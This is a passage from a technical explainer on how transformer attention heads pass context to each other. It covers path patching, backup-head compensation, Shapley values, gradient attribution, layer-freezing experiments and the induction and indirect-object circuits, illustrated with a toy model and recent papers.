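2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the alternative prompt and holding all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs and the rescaling recompute as usual. Record what the receiver would have computed from this altered stream.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, changing only the receiver, which takes the recorded value. Compare the prediction with the original one.

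With E as the sender and R as the receiver, the recorded value is 0 and $y$ falls by 1.2, so all of E's effect goes through R. If the receiver is instead the final residual stream at the colon, the change in $y$ is E's direct effect, which is 0. *Interpretability in the Wild* also uses the final stream as a receiver but lets the MLPs recompute, so its direct effects include routes from a head through MLPs to the logits. McGrath and colleagues would count those routes as indirect.

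A receiver can also be just the queries, keys or values of a head. In the version of the toy model where E's output also attracts R's attention to the comma, R adds 1.75 to $y$. Patching only R's keys returns its attention to 0.5 and lowers $y$ by 0.55, to 1.2. Patching only its values leaves R with nothing to copy and lowers $y$ by 1.75. Effects along separate routes can't simply be added. Here the two losses add up to 2.30, more than the total preference of 1.75, because attending to the comma helps only if the comma holds something to copy.

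Researchers typically start from the output and work backwards, finding the heads that affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained on different languages, calls path patching the most widely accepted technique in the field, but notes that it only shows which heads are important when used alone. To find out what a head computes, researchers need further evidence, such as its attention pattern.

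### Compensation by other heads

The effect of removing a head can be smaller than the head's contribution. Suppose the toy model has a backup head B, which reads the comma as R does but adds nothing while R is active and 0.9 when R is removed. Ablating R lowers $y$ only from 1.2 to 0.9, so R appears to contribute 0.3, although it supplied the whole 1.2 in the normal run. Ablating B alone leaves $y$ unchanged, and ablating both heads lowers it by 1.2.

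McGrath and colleagues found compensation of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer. Ablating a layer should reduce this logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since it might also disrupt later components. For most prompts and layers, the reduction was smaller. In the middle layers, later components offset about 70% of the lost direct effect. A later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than it did without the ablation, and late MLPs that normally lower that logit lowered it less.

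These experiments removed whole layers, but Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined compensation as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found that compensation was usually partial and varied so much from token to token that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

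They attributed perhaps 30% of the compensation to rescaling, which raises the remaining logits when a head's removal shortens the final vector, but warned that this figure is only a rough guide. Another part came from a few MLP neurons that had been offsetting the head's output. If a neuron subtracts 0.7 for every 1 that the head adds, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is only 0.3.

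*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reused the task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

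To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the name movers are removed. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation and 50% for guessing. Holding the rescaling fixed raised the figure to 98%, so rescaling does not explain these backups. On other mechanisms, the score's average rank correlation with measured compensation was only 0.12.

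Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on at all. In their account, the compensating components are already responding to the head in the normal run. The toy model shows why a single ablation can't distinguish these two possibilities. If we replace head B with a neuron that subtracts 0.9 whenever R adds 1.2, the normal run has $y = 0.3$ and removing R takes $y$ to 0, the same drop of 0.3 as with head B.

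To test whether later units switch on only when a signal is lost or respond gradually as it weakens, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps. In four open models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons gradually towards their values for the opposite statement and measured the contributions of 81 later units. If a unit switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat at first. Instead, the contributions of 68 units followed a roughly straight line. Of these, 52 contributed more as the signal weakened and 16 contributed less. In GPT-2 small, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven increased as the signal weakened. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked.

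The evidence comes mainly from one task and from units chosen because their weights favour or suppress words about truth. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a straight line. Gong and colleagues' figures are still compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' account, because the "dormant" backups already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed.

Components also commonly oppose each other outside ablation experiments. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of the seven model families examined, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the output often made the next layer write in the direction of the removed output instead. This pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads, because GPT-2 doesn't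 show it.

Compensation may make reading heads look less important than gathering heads. In the toy model with B, ablating E still causes the full drop of 1.2, because R and B both depend on what E stored at the comma. McGrath and colleagues found that early attention layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, which fits this picture, although removing a whole early layer disrupts much more than the gathering of context. Rushing and Nanda also report, but only anecdotally, that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token.

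### Dividing the credit

Ablation can also assign too much credit. In the original toy model, ablating either E or R lowers the preference by 1.2. These effects add up to 2.4, twice the actual preference, because the model needs both heads and each one gets credit for the whole effect.

Shapley values, from game theory, divide the total so that the shares add up. The calculation starts with no heads active, adds them one at a time in some order, and notes how much each one changes the output when it joins. A head's value is its average change over all possible orders. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives the formula as

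$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f\big(P_k^{\pi} \cup \{k\}\big) - f\big(P_k^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the number of heads, $\pi$ is an order, $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of heads that come before head $k$, and $f$ is the output with only the given heads active. The paper applies it to a separate classifier trained on statistics of the heads, so its values describe that classifier and not the language model's own predictions.

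E and R can be added in two orders. In both, the first head adds 0 and the second adds 1.2, so averaging over the two orders gives each head a Shapley value of 0.6. With backup head B there are six orders, and the values are 0.75 for E, 0.30 for R and 0.15 for B. They still sum to 1.2, but B has a positive value even though it adds nothing in the normal run. We also can't tell from a value of 0.6 that removing either head alone would eliminate the preference.

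Computing exact values is infeasible for whole models. TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 22 layers of 32 heads. Those 704 heads have $2^{704}$ possible subsets, and each subset would need its own run.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, proposes a cheaper score and finds the most important TinyLlama heads in layers 8 to 16. The score is

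$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} I(i;j)$$

where $H_i$ measures how much the positions that head $i$ attends to most vary across 500 maths problems, and $I(i;j)$ measures how much information those positions give about the corresponding positions for head $j$. It ignores interactions among three or more heads and compares only heads in the same layer, so it leaves out any interaction between a gathering head and the reading head that depends on it.

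The score has more serious problems. It doesn't include the model's output, so it counts variable attention as importance. The term for pairs has the opposite sign from the one the paper's general formula gives, so overlap with other heads raises a head's score when it should lower it. With 500 problems, neither quantity can exceed $\ln 500 \approx 6.215$. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer reached that limit, which happens when a head's record differs on every problem, whatever the head does.

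Bouchaffra tested the score against predictions only in GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less. The result for layers 8 to 16 is therefore weak evidence about which heads contribute to predictions, and it does not show which of them gather context.

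*Causal Head Gating* (2025) jointly learns one adjustable gate per head, which avoids counting subsets. The gates classify heads as helping, interfering or irrelevant, and these classifications generally agree with ablation and causal mediation analysis. However, a head's role can vary between fits. One possible reason is redundancy, since if a model can use either R or B, a fit may keep either one.

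### Gradient approximations

Testing one head at a time takes a run for every head and every prompt, and testing routes takes many more. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all patches from gradients:

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\partial y}{\partial h} \cdot (h' - h)$$

The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then backpropagates through one of the runs to get the gradient for every head at once. Estimating a head's effect from its gradient assumes that $y$ keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from $h$ to $h'$.

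In the original toy model, the assumption holds exactly. The gradient of $y$ with respect to E's output is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, and $0.75 \times (-1.6) = -1.2$. The assumption fails when E also attracts R's attention. The gradient at the start is then about 1.39, so the estimated loss is 2.23, but the true loss is 1.75. The estimate is too high because R attends less to the comma as E's output shrinks, so each further reduction matters less.

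Gradients can also miss compensation. If B became active only after most of R's output was removed, the gradient would not include B's response, and attribution patching would estimate the drop from removing R at 1.2 instead of 0.3. Gong and colleagues found that attribution patching on the intact GPT-2 small ranked a backup above another head only 65% of the time. When they compared gradients before and after removing the name movers, a refined version did so 94% of the time. Measuring only the intact model seems to have been a bigger problem than using gradients.

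*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to choose which heads to test. In context-aware translation, the right word can depend on an earlier sentence. For example, the gender of a German pronoun depends on the noun it refers to. An existing test forces a head to put 0.99 of its attention on the relevant cue, then measures whether the model picks the right translation more often. Running this test on every head for every type of link between words would take thousands of evaluations per model.

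Maka and colleagues instead computed how a small increase in each attention weight would affect a loss that compares the right word with the wrong ones. They averaged these gradients over all examples and ran the full test only on the top 3% of candidates, or the top 15% for two phenomena with fewer known links. This cut computation by more than 96% and let them cover four models and 50 phenomena, where they count each combination of model, language pair and type of ambiguity as a separate phenomenon.

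The choice of loss mattered. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.45 and 0.68 with their loss, but below 0.04 in six of seven tests with the ordinary loss for the right word alone. Averaging also mattered, because the gradient for a single example often changed sign as the attention weight varied.

The method requires the researcher to know which words should be linked. It also measures whether more attention to a cue would help, not whether the model depends on the head. Many heads that already attended strongly to the cue brought no improvement when forced to attend more. Reducing the attention in two of these heads did no significant harm either, perhaps because other heads did the same job. The results for formality and word inflection were not statistically significant.

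| Question | Measure | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much does the prediction depend on this head? | Ablation (total effect) | Other components compensate, and the result depends on the replacement |
| Does this head carry the difference between two prompts? | Activation patching, or the average indirect effect over many prompts (total effect) | The route stays unknown, and averages hide variation |
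| Does this head act on the logits itself? | Path patching to the final stream, or direct logit attribution (direct effect) | Gathering heads score close to zero |
| Does this head act through that one? | Path patching between the two heads | Effects along separate routes need not add up |
| How much of the total belongs to each head? | Shapley values | Exact values need too many runs, and inactive backups get credit |
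| Which heads are worth testing? | Attribution patching and other gradient methods | A local slope can misjudge large changes and miss backups |

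## At what depth does a model stop needing earlier tokens?

When a researcher disables a single head, other heads may compensate and hide its contribution. Changing whole layers makes this less likely. Suppose we stop the last token from attending to any earlier position, from some layer upward. If the prediction stays the same, everything it depends on had already reached the last token before that layer. Repeating the test from different starting layers gives an estimate of the depth at which a model stops needing earlier tokens.

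### What later layers can still add

As explained earlier, later layers cannot add to the total information about the next token. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* writes this limit as

$$I\big(X_{t+1};\, H^{(\ell+1)}\big) \le I\big(X_{t+1};\, H^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $X_{t+1}$ is the next token, $H^{(\ell)}$ is the set of vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds for any computation that takes no new input.

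The limit applies to all positions together. The vector at a single position can still gain information, because attention heads copy it from other positions. Suppose the texts "Bonjour, Max:" and "Hello, Max:" are equally common. After the French text the next word is "oui" with probability 0.9 and "yes" with probability 0.1, and after the English text the probabilities are reversed. Before any head has acted, the vector at the colon is the same in both texts, so the best prediction from that vector alone is 50% for each word. Compared with a prediction that uses the whole text, the average extra loss is

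$$\ln 2 - \left(0.9 \ln\tfrac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \ln 10\right) \approx 0.368$$

where $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ is the average loss of the 50/50 prediction and the bracket, about 0.325, is the loss that remains with the right probabilities.

Once an attention head has copied information about which language the text is in to the colon's position, later layers can compute the right probabilities from the vector there, and this extra loss can fall to zero.

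The same paper separates this loss, which comes from information missing from a representation, from the loss a model adds by using its representation badly. If the colon's vector supports only a 50/50 prediction and the model predicts 60/40, it loses another 0.020 on average. Later MLPs could remove the 0.020 by working on the colon's vector alone, but only attention to the rest of the text can remove the 0.368.

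The inequality doesn't predict the depth at which the colon receives the information. A model could move the information there in the first layer or the last, so the depth has to be measured.

### Freezing, noise and skipped attention

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, measured it in four open models with six or seven billion parameters, which are small and several generations old by 2026 standards. They ran each model normally up to some layer $k$ and then made one of four changes:

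- Freezing keeps every earlier position at the vector it had after layer $k$, and all higher layers read those old vectors.
- Noise replaces the earlier positions' vectors after layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffles their entries. Higher layers then run as usual.
- Skipping removes the attention part of every layer above $k$ and leaves the MLPs.
- Swapping replaces the vectors of one word, such as "Italy", with those of another, such as "France", taken from a different prompt.

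These changes test different things, which is easiest to see in the toy model. In a 32-layer version, gathering head E is in layer 10 and writes "French" at the comma. Reading head R is in layer 20 and uses that information at the colon.

| Change after layer $k$ | Question it answers | Harmless in the toy model from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freezing earlier positions | Do those positions need further processing? | Layer 10 |
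| Noise at earlier positions | Does the last token still read their content? | Layer 20 |
| Skipping attention | Does the last token still need attention at all? | Layer 20 |
| Swapping "Bonjour" for "Hello" | Does any head still read from that word's own position? | Layer 10 |

If we freeze the comma after layer 10, it keeps the information E wrote there, and R works normally. Noise after layer 10 destroys that information before R can use it. So a model may still depend heavily on earlier tokens even if freezing them does no harm. If freezing becomes harmless at an earlier layer than noise does, reading heads are probably active in the layers between.

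Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested models on 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?", each preceded by one worked example. Three of their models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, each with 32 layers, answered these questions. Freezing did little damage from about layer 15 upward, while noise and skipped attention became harmless only from about layers 20 to 25. In almost all cases, changes up to a critical layer left the model close to chance, and changes after it did much less damage. The critical layer varied from 8 (Llama2, freezing) to 25 (Yi, shuffling).

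On these questions, earlier positions seem to hold what the model needs by about the middle of its depth, and the last token seems to finish reading from them by about two thirds or three quarters of the way through. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe two phases, in which the model first gathers information from previous tokens and then processes it internally. The difference between the freezing and noise results suggests that the first phase also has two parts, preparing the earlier positions and reading from them.

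Swapping the country gave an equally sharp transition. Replacing the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" at depths up to about two thirds of the model, but had no effect in the top third. In the toy model, a swapped word stops mattering as soon as a gathering head has copied its information elsewhere. The late transition here suggests that heads kept reading the country from its own position for most of the model's depth, rather than from an early copy at another token. This may not extend to facts that depend on many words, because a question about one country gives a model little to combine.

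A change that leaves the answer correct is stronger evidence than one that makes it wrong, because a wrong answer may result from giving a layer vectors unlike any it received in training, and not from a real need for the missing information. For example, freezing after layer 12 gives layer 25 vectors that look like those of layer 12, and random vectors are even less like its training inputs. The true depths could therefore be lower than the measured ones. Freezing also can't detect gathering at the last token itself, where a head may collect cues directly from several earlier positions.

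### Arithmetic, reading and summaries

The later tasks fit the two phases less well. For arithmetic, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Llemma-7B, a model adapted for mathematics, because the other models did badly. The problems added or subtracted two or three single-digit numbers, such as "1+2+3=". Even when left unchanged, Llemma solved only about 80% of the problems with two numbers and 50% of those with three.

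Freezing was again harmless from layer 16. Noise was harmless only in the top tenth of the layers, and accuracy rose steadily with depth instead of jumping at a critical layer. The vectors at the digits therefore needed no further processing in the top half, but the last token seems to have kept attending to them almost until the final layer.

Skipping attention reduced arithmetic accuracy to chance in every case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum matters, so the model may need attention in every layer. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the last few layers, where noise did no harm and the content of the digits was apparently no longer needed. Besides this content, skipping attention removes what each head copies from the current position and any constant output that later layers depend on. Zero ablation of a single head also removes these parts of its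 output.

The models differed on SQuAD, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is a stretch of a given paragraph. Llama2 still performed well under every change in its upper layers, and some changes improved its score. Yi performed well only under freezing. Mistral reached its normal score under freezing only when the freezing began at layer 30 of 32, and its score never fully recovered under noise.

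| Task and model | Freezing harmless from | Noise harmless from | Skipping attention harmless from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals, three models | About layer 15 | Layers 20 to 25 | Layers 20 to 25 |
| Arithmetic, Llemma | Layer 16 | Top tenth only | Never |
| SQuAD, Llama2 | Layers 18 to 20 | Layers 25 to 27 | Layer 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | Layer 25 | Never | Never |
| SQuAD, Mistral | Layer 30 | Never | Never |

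When its top half is frozen, Mistral answers questions about capitals as well as the other models do, so its poor result on SQuAD isn't due to a general weakness. One possible reason for that result is that SQuAD answers can be several words long. To copy one, the model has to find the next word in the paragraph at every step, and the heads that do this may be close to the output. Gema and colleagues' results on Qwen3 models fit this explanation, since the heads that mattered most for retrieving an answer from a long text were in the last quarter of the layers. But the explanation doesn't show why Llama2, which has as many layers as Mistral, didn't need its upper layers.

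The researchers also had the models summarise 100 news articles. Freezing from about layer 20 did not lower Llama2's score, and freezing left Mistral's slightly below normal, but noise clearly lowered both. Even with freezing, which leaves attention in place, the layer by which the models had finished processing earlier tokens ranged from about the middle to almost the top. With noise, there was often no such layer. The strongest version of the two-phase account holds for short factual questions, but the evidence is weaker for tasks that require a model to keep using information from a text.

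### When distant text arrives

These experiments treat all earlier tokens alike, but a model might take in neighbouring words first and distant ones later. A truncated-context test examines this by running the model twice, once on a long text and once on only the last few tokens of it, and comparing the vectors at the final token after every layer. Because all vectors in a layer tend to share a large common component, researchers first subtract the layer's mean $\mu_\ell$:

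$$s_\ell = \cos\big(x_\ell^{\text{full}} - \mu_\ell,\; x_\ell^{\text{short}} - \mu_\ell\big)$$

A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so the missing text has not changed the direction by that layer. On a varied sample of text, the similarity for a window of five tokens was high in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then levelled off. Keeping only the current token gave a much lower similarity even after the first layer. The early layers therefore used context, much of it from nearby tokens.

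The evidence that layers divide the work by distance is weak, though. The curves for windows of five and ten tokens fell almost in parallel, so there was no sign that some layers handle the nearest words and others handle those slightly further away. A fall in similarity also doesn't show exactly which layer brought in distant text, because later MLPs can enlarge a small difference that an earlier head introduced. In the toy model, if we keep only the last three tokens, ", Max:", the vector at the comma changes in layer 10 but the vector at the colon doesn't change until layer 20, so the test gives different depths for the same information depending on the position we look at.

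Results from BERT seem at first to contradict the finding that upper layers can do without earlier tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributed to each token's vector. The word at the token's own position contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In deeper layers, the relative contribution of immediate neighbours fell and that of words more than ten positions away rose, although most of the context still came from nearby words. The texts averaged only 58 tokens, so even the distant words were in something like the previous clause or sentence.

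Both findings can be true because Brunner and colleagues measured what a vector has accumulated from other tokens, while Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested whether a model still needs to read from earlier positions. In the toy model, "Bonjour" contributes nothing to the vector at the colon until R acts in layer 20. After that, the vector contains its contribution, and replacing every earlier position with noise makes no difference. So distant text can contribute most to a vector when the model no longer needs to read from the positions that held it.

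As with Pascual and colleagues' gradient shares, a large share for distant words in a late layer doesn't show that a late head attended far back, because an earlier head may have moved the information closer. BERT also has no causal mask, so its layers are hard to compare with those in the noise experiments.

Tracing a prediction backwards through the layers can show which token the information came from and which positions it passed through. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the difference between two logits and divide it among the vectors at every position, working back one layer at a time. If we hold the attention weights fixed, this kind of calculation assigns the toy model's whole preference of 1.2 to the colon after layer 20, to the comma between layers 10 and 20, and to "Bonjour" before layer 10. The method doesn't alter the run,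 so it avoids the unnatural vectors that freezing and noise create, but it relies on approximate rules for the non-linear parts of the model.

Tan and colleagues used the method on Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters to study why a model preferred a wrong token to the right one. Their prompts included agent tasks that averaged more than 12,000 tokens. The traces were informative for only some failures.

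### Proposed stages of processing

*SHISHULM* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2025) summarises three accounts that divide a transformer's depth into stages. In one, Lad and others propose four stages: joining word fragments into words, building features, combining predictions, and sharpening the final distribution. In another, de Llano and others propose three stages: mixing, compressing and refining. During mixing, in the first 20% of the depth, attention is diffuse and spreads information widely between positions. During compressing, from 20% to 85%, the model compresses its representations, and heads stop mixing by attending to positions that supply almost nothing. During refining, in the last 15%, attention becomes local and refines the result.

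In the experiments on capitals, the last token in Llama2, Mistral and Yi still needed content from earlier positions in layer 15 and beyond, so mixing does not stop completely at 20% depth, which is about layer 6 in a 32-layer model. The account could still describe the average head. Most heads might do little in the middle layers while a few move the information that determines the answer, and an average over all heads would hide those few. The average pattern also seems to vary between models, since the high share of attention to nearly empty positions in Mistral-7B, described earlier, occurs mostly in its early layers.

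The three stages also conflict with the common view that middle layers integrate context. Part of the disagreement may be about what "integrate" means. A head that moves information about a sentence's subject to the last token is integrating context, but it can do this without attending to many positions, so measures of how widely attention spreads would classify it as doing little mixing.

In the third account, as Kumar and Srinivasan describe it, Csordás and others (2025) compared representations across models of different sizes and found that layers correspond best at the same fractional depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers. A larger model would then spread the same stages over more layers rather than add new kinds of computation. Csordás and others also found that the later half of the layers uses much of its capacity to match the output distribution and little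 to integrate new information.

On the capitals task, freezing became harmless at about 0.47 of the model's depth and noise at 0.63 to 0.78. If the same fractions hold in larger models, freezing would become harmless at about layer 38 of an 80-layer model, and noise at layers 50 to 62. This is only an extrapolation from one simple task. On SQuAD, the depths can differ greatly even between models with the same number of layers, so size is unlikely to be the only factor.

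### Training a model with less attention

The upper layers of a finished model may depend on attention only because they were trained with it. To test this, Kumar and Srinivasan trained new versions of MobileLLM, a family of small language models, after removing attention from the top layers.

Removing attention layers without adding anything back made the 125-million- and 350-million-parameter models worse. When Kumar and Srinivasan added enough MLPs near the top to restore the original number of parameters, the models performed about as well as the originals. This stopped working when fewer than about half of the attention layers remained. Keeping two thirds of them gave the best results among the models with fewer attention layers, so they used that proportion for the larger sizes, where they did not have the resources to test others.

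| Model size | Perplexity with full attention | Perplexity with two thirds of the attention layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 14.55 | 14.44 |
| 350 million | 12.49 | 12.60 |
| 600 million | 11.70 | 11.65 |
| 1 billion | 11.03 | 11.03 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.67 | 10.54 |

All these models were trained on 50 billion tokens, and lower perplexity is better. The differences are small and go in both directions, so attention in the upper layers seems to have had no clear benefit over extra MLPs.

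The researchers also made neighbouring MLP-only layers share weights, to test whether the extra MLPs helped by adding parameters or by adding steps of computation. Sharing reduced the model from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.3 billion and raised its perplexity only from 10.54 to 10.75. They conclude that the extra steps matter more than the extra parameters. This is consistent with the information limit, because layers without attention can still make the information at a position easier to use.

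The experiment shows that small models can finish reading earlier tokens by about two thirds of the way through their attention layers. Ordinary models may still spread this work over their full depth, so the result doesn't show that attention in their top third is idle. In the toy model, R could just as well sit in layer 12 as in layer 20 and leave its output in the stream for higher layers. Training a model without upper attention favors the earlier position.

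Perplexity on general text is also a lenient test, because nearby words are enough to predict many tokens. The reduced models scored higher on average across eight question-answering benchmarks, but the largest gain is probably an accident. At 125 million parameters, the average rose from 37.58 to 41.26, mostly because the score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, rose from 37.58 to 62.08. Those two BoolQ scores add up to almost 100, as we'd expect if one model answered "no" nearly every time and the other "yes". Without BoolQ, the averages are 37.6 and 38.3. None of the eight benchmarks requires a model to retrieve details from a long document, which is where upper attention mattered most in the older experiments.

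### How task and training affect depth

Arithmetic required earlier tokens for longer than capitals did, and a study of a more recent model found a related difference between tasks. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, wanted to merge several fine-tuned models into one, and for this they needed to know which heads each task uses. For each head $h$ and task $t$ they measured $A_{h,t}$, the average length of the head's output, and compared it with the head's average $\mu_h$ over all tasks:

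$$S_{h,t} = \frac{A_{h,t} - \mu_h}{\mu_h}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If a head's output has length 1.6 on coding and 0.8 on each of three other tasks, its average length is 1.0 and its selectivity for coding is 0.6.

Li and colleagues examined the 20% of heads most selective for each of four tasks in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The coding and mathematics heads were more concentrated in deeper layers, and the two groups overlapped moderately. The heads for safety (handling harmful requests) appeared more often in shallower layers, and the instruction-following heads were spread more broadly.

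A plausible reading is that a model can recognise a harmful request from a few cues in its early layers, but has to use earlier digits or variable names repeatedly to continue a calculation or a program. The noise results on arithmetic fit this reading. The selectivity score can't confirm it, because the length of a head's output doesn't show whether the head gathers context, reads it, or affects the prediction at all. The score also depends on which tasks are compared. Li and colleagues do not treat the pattern as strictly localising the tasks.

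Training can also change how much a model draws on earlier text. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with either eight relevant documents or none before each question. They then gave both versions supporting documents and measured the largest share of attention that any head in each layer gave to those documents. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with documents raised this share in all four subjects, mainly in the middle layers.

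That agrees with the view that middle layers integrate context, but only as far as attention weights can be trusted. In a separate experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues found some evidence that attention is responsible for the change in behaviour. They trained models with the same kind of documents, but updated only the attention weights in some and only the MLPs in others. Models with updated attention made better use of supporting documents, but misleading documents harmed them more. Models with updated MLPs did better when there were no documents. The researchers updated attention in all layers at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the middle layers in particular caused the difference.

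## How do earlier heads tell later heads where to look?

In the original toy model, gathering head E changed what reading head R copied from the comma, while R's attention stayed fixed. An earlier head can also change where a later head attends, by writing information that enters the later head's queries or keys. The best-studied circuits in language models work this way. In the simplest, this information is only the identity of a neighbouring token, but in others it is closer to a latent variable.

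### The induction circuit

Induction heads let a model continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Take "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the likely next word is "Sally". The circuit has two steps:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and copies "Aunt" into the residual stream there.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query contains the current token. It matches the key at "Sally", which now also contains "Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally" and raises its logit.

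The previous-token head steers the later head by changing the keys it matches against. This circuit needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Sally" and the second "Aunt" share no information until the previous-token head has copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that one-layer models failed to learn this kind of task. In a two-layer model, both kinds of head appeared together, just as the loss dropped.

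The same attention pattern can also arise through the queries. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version in which a duplicate-token head at the second "Aunt" attends to the first one and copies its position. The induction head's query then contains that position and matches the key of the token after the first "Aunt". An attention plot looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the keys and queries separately.

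A previous-token head gathers only the identity of the preceding token, so simple induction is weak evidence that heads collect cues about a wider context.

### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its name-mover heads copy the name to the output, and *Interpretability in the Wild* traced what makes those heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

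At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position. Induction heads at the same place attend to "went", the token after the first "John", and supply similar information. At the last token, "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) then give about half their attention to the second "John" and copy what is stored there. The paper calls them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, John. Their output enters the name movers' queries and lowers the name movers' attention to the first "John", which leaves more for "Mary".

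When the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' contribution to these queries with their contribution from a sentence about three unrelated people, the name movers attended more to "John". The contribution contains both the repeated name and its position, but the position matters more. Altering only the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering only the name caused less than 8%. So the induction heads' output acts as a pointer to the first "John" rather than a prediction of "went".

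Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that the position signal is very simple. They split each head's output-value matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction. One or two of these parts account for most of an S-inhibition head's link to a name mover. Setting one head's output to a point along such a direction could switch the name mover's attention from one name to the other, whatever the prompt said about who was giving the drink. They did not find an equally narrow channel from previous-token heads to induction heads. That link presumably needs more dimensions because it has to distinguish thousands of tokens, not just two positions.

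The S-inhibition heads have more than one role. They read what earlier heads stored at the second "John", and what they write influences where later heads attend.

The account is also incomplete. When the researchers mean-ablated everything outside the 26-head circuit, GPT-2 kept 87% of its usual logit margin between the names. But removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 on a margin of 3.56. The task doesn't require such a chain, either. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a model with one layer and two heads learned a symbolic version of the task perfectly, even though heads in the same layer can't use each other's output.

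### When a token has several successors

Simple induction fails when the same token has had different successors. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and Aunt May, an induction head that matches only "Aunt" has no reason to prefer either. Saanum and colleagues designed their chunk task around this problem. A small version uses the chunks "b c a" and "c b a":

b c a | c b a | b c

The bars only mark the chunks and are not in the prompt. The next token should be "a" because the current chunk can only be "b c a". But "c" has occurred twice before, followed once by "a" and once by "b", so a plain induction head attends equally to both successors.

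In the main experiments, each chunk was a different ordering of the same eight random tokens. Four chunks, each used eight times in shuffled order, made a sequence of 256 tokens. A harder version also arranged chunks into larger groups, so that the token after a chunk depended on which group the chunk was in.

Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict these sequences within the prompt. To find induction heads, the researchers looked for heads that attend to successors when a list of random tokens repeats. Some of these heads were static and attended to successors from matching and non-matching chunks alike. Others were adaptive, and their attention shifted towards successors from matching chunks as the sequence went on. The static heads were in earlier layers than the adaptive ones.

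Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance accuracy and severely impaired the largest. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. Prediction on this task clearly depends on induction heads, but this result doesn't explain how the adaptive ones come to attend more to the right successor.

### Context-matching heads

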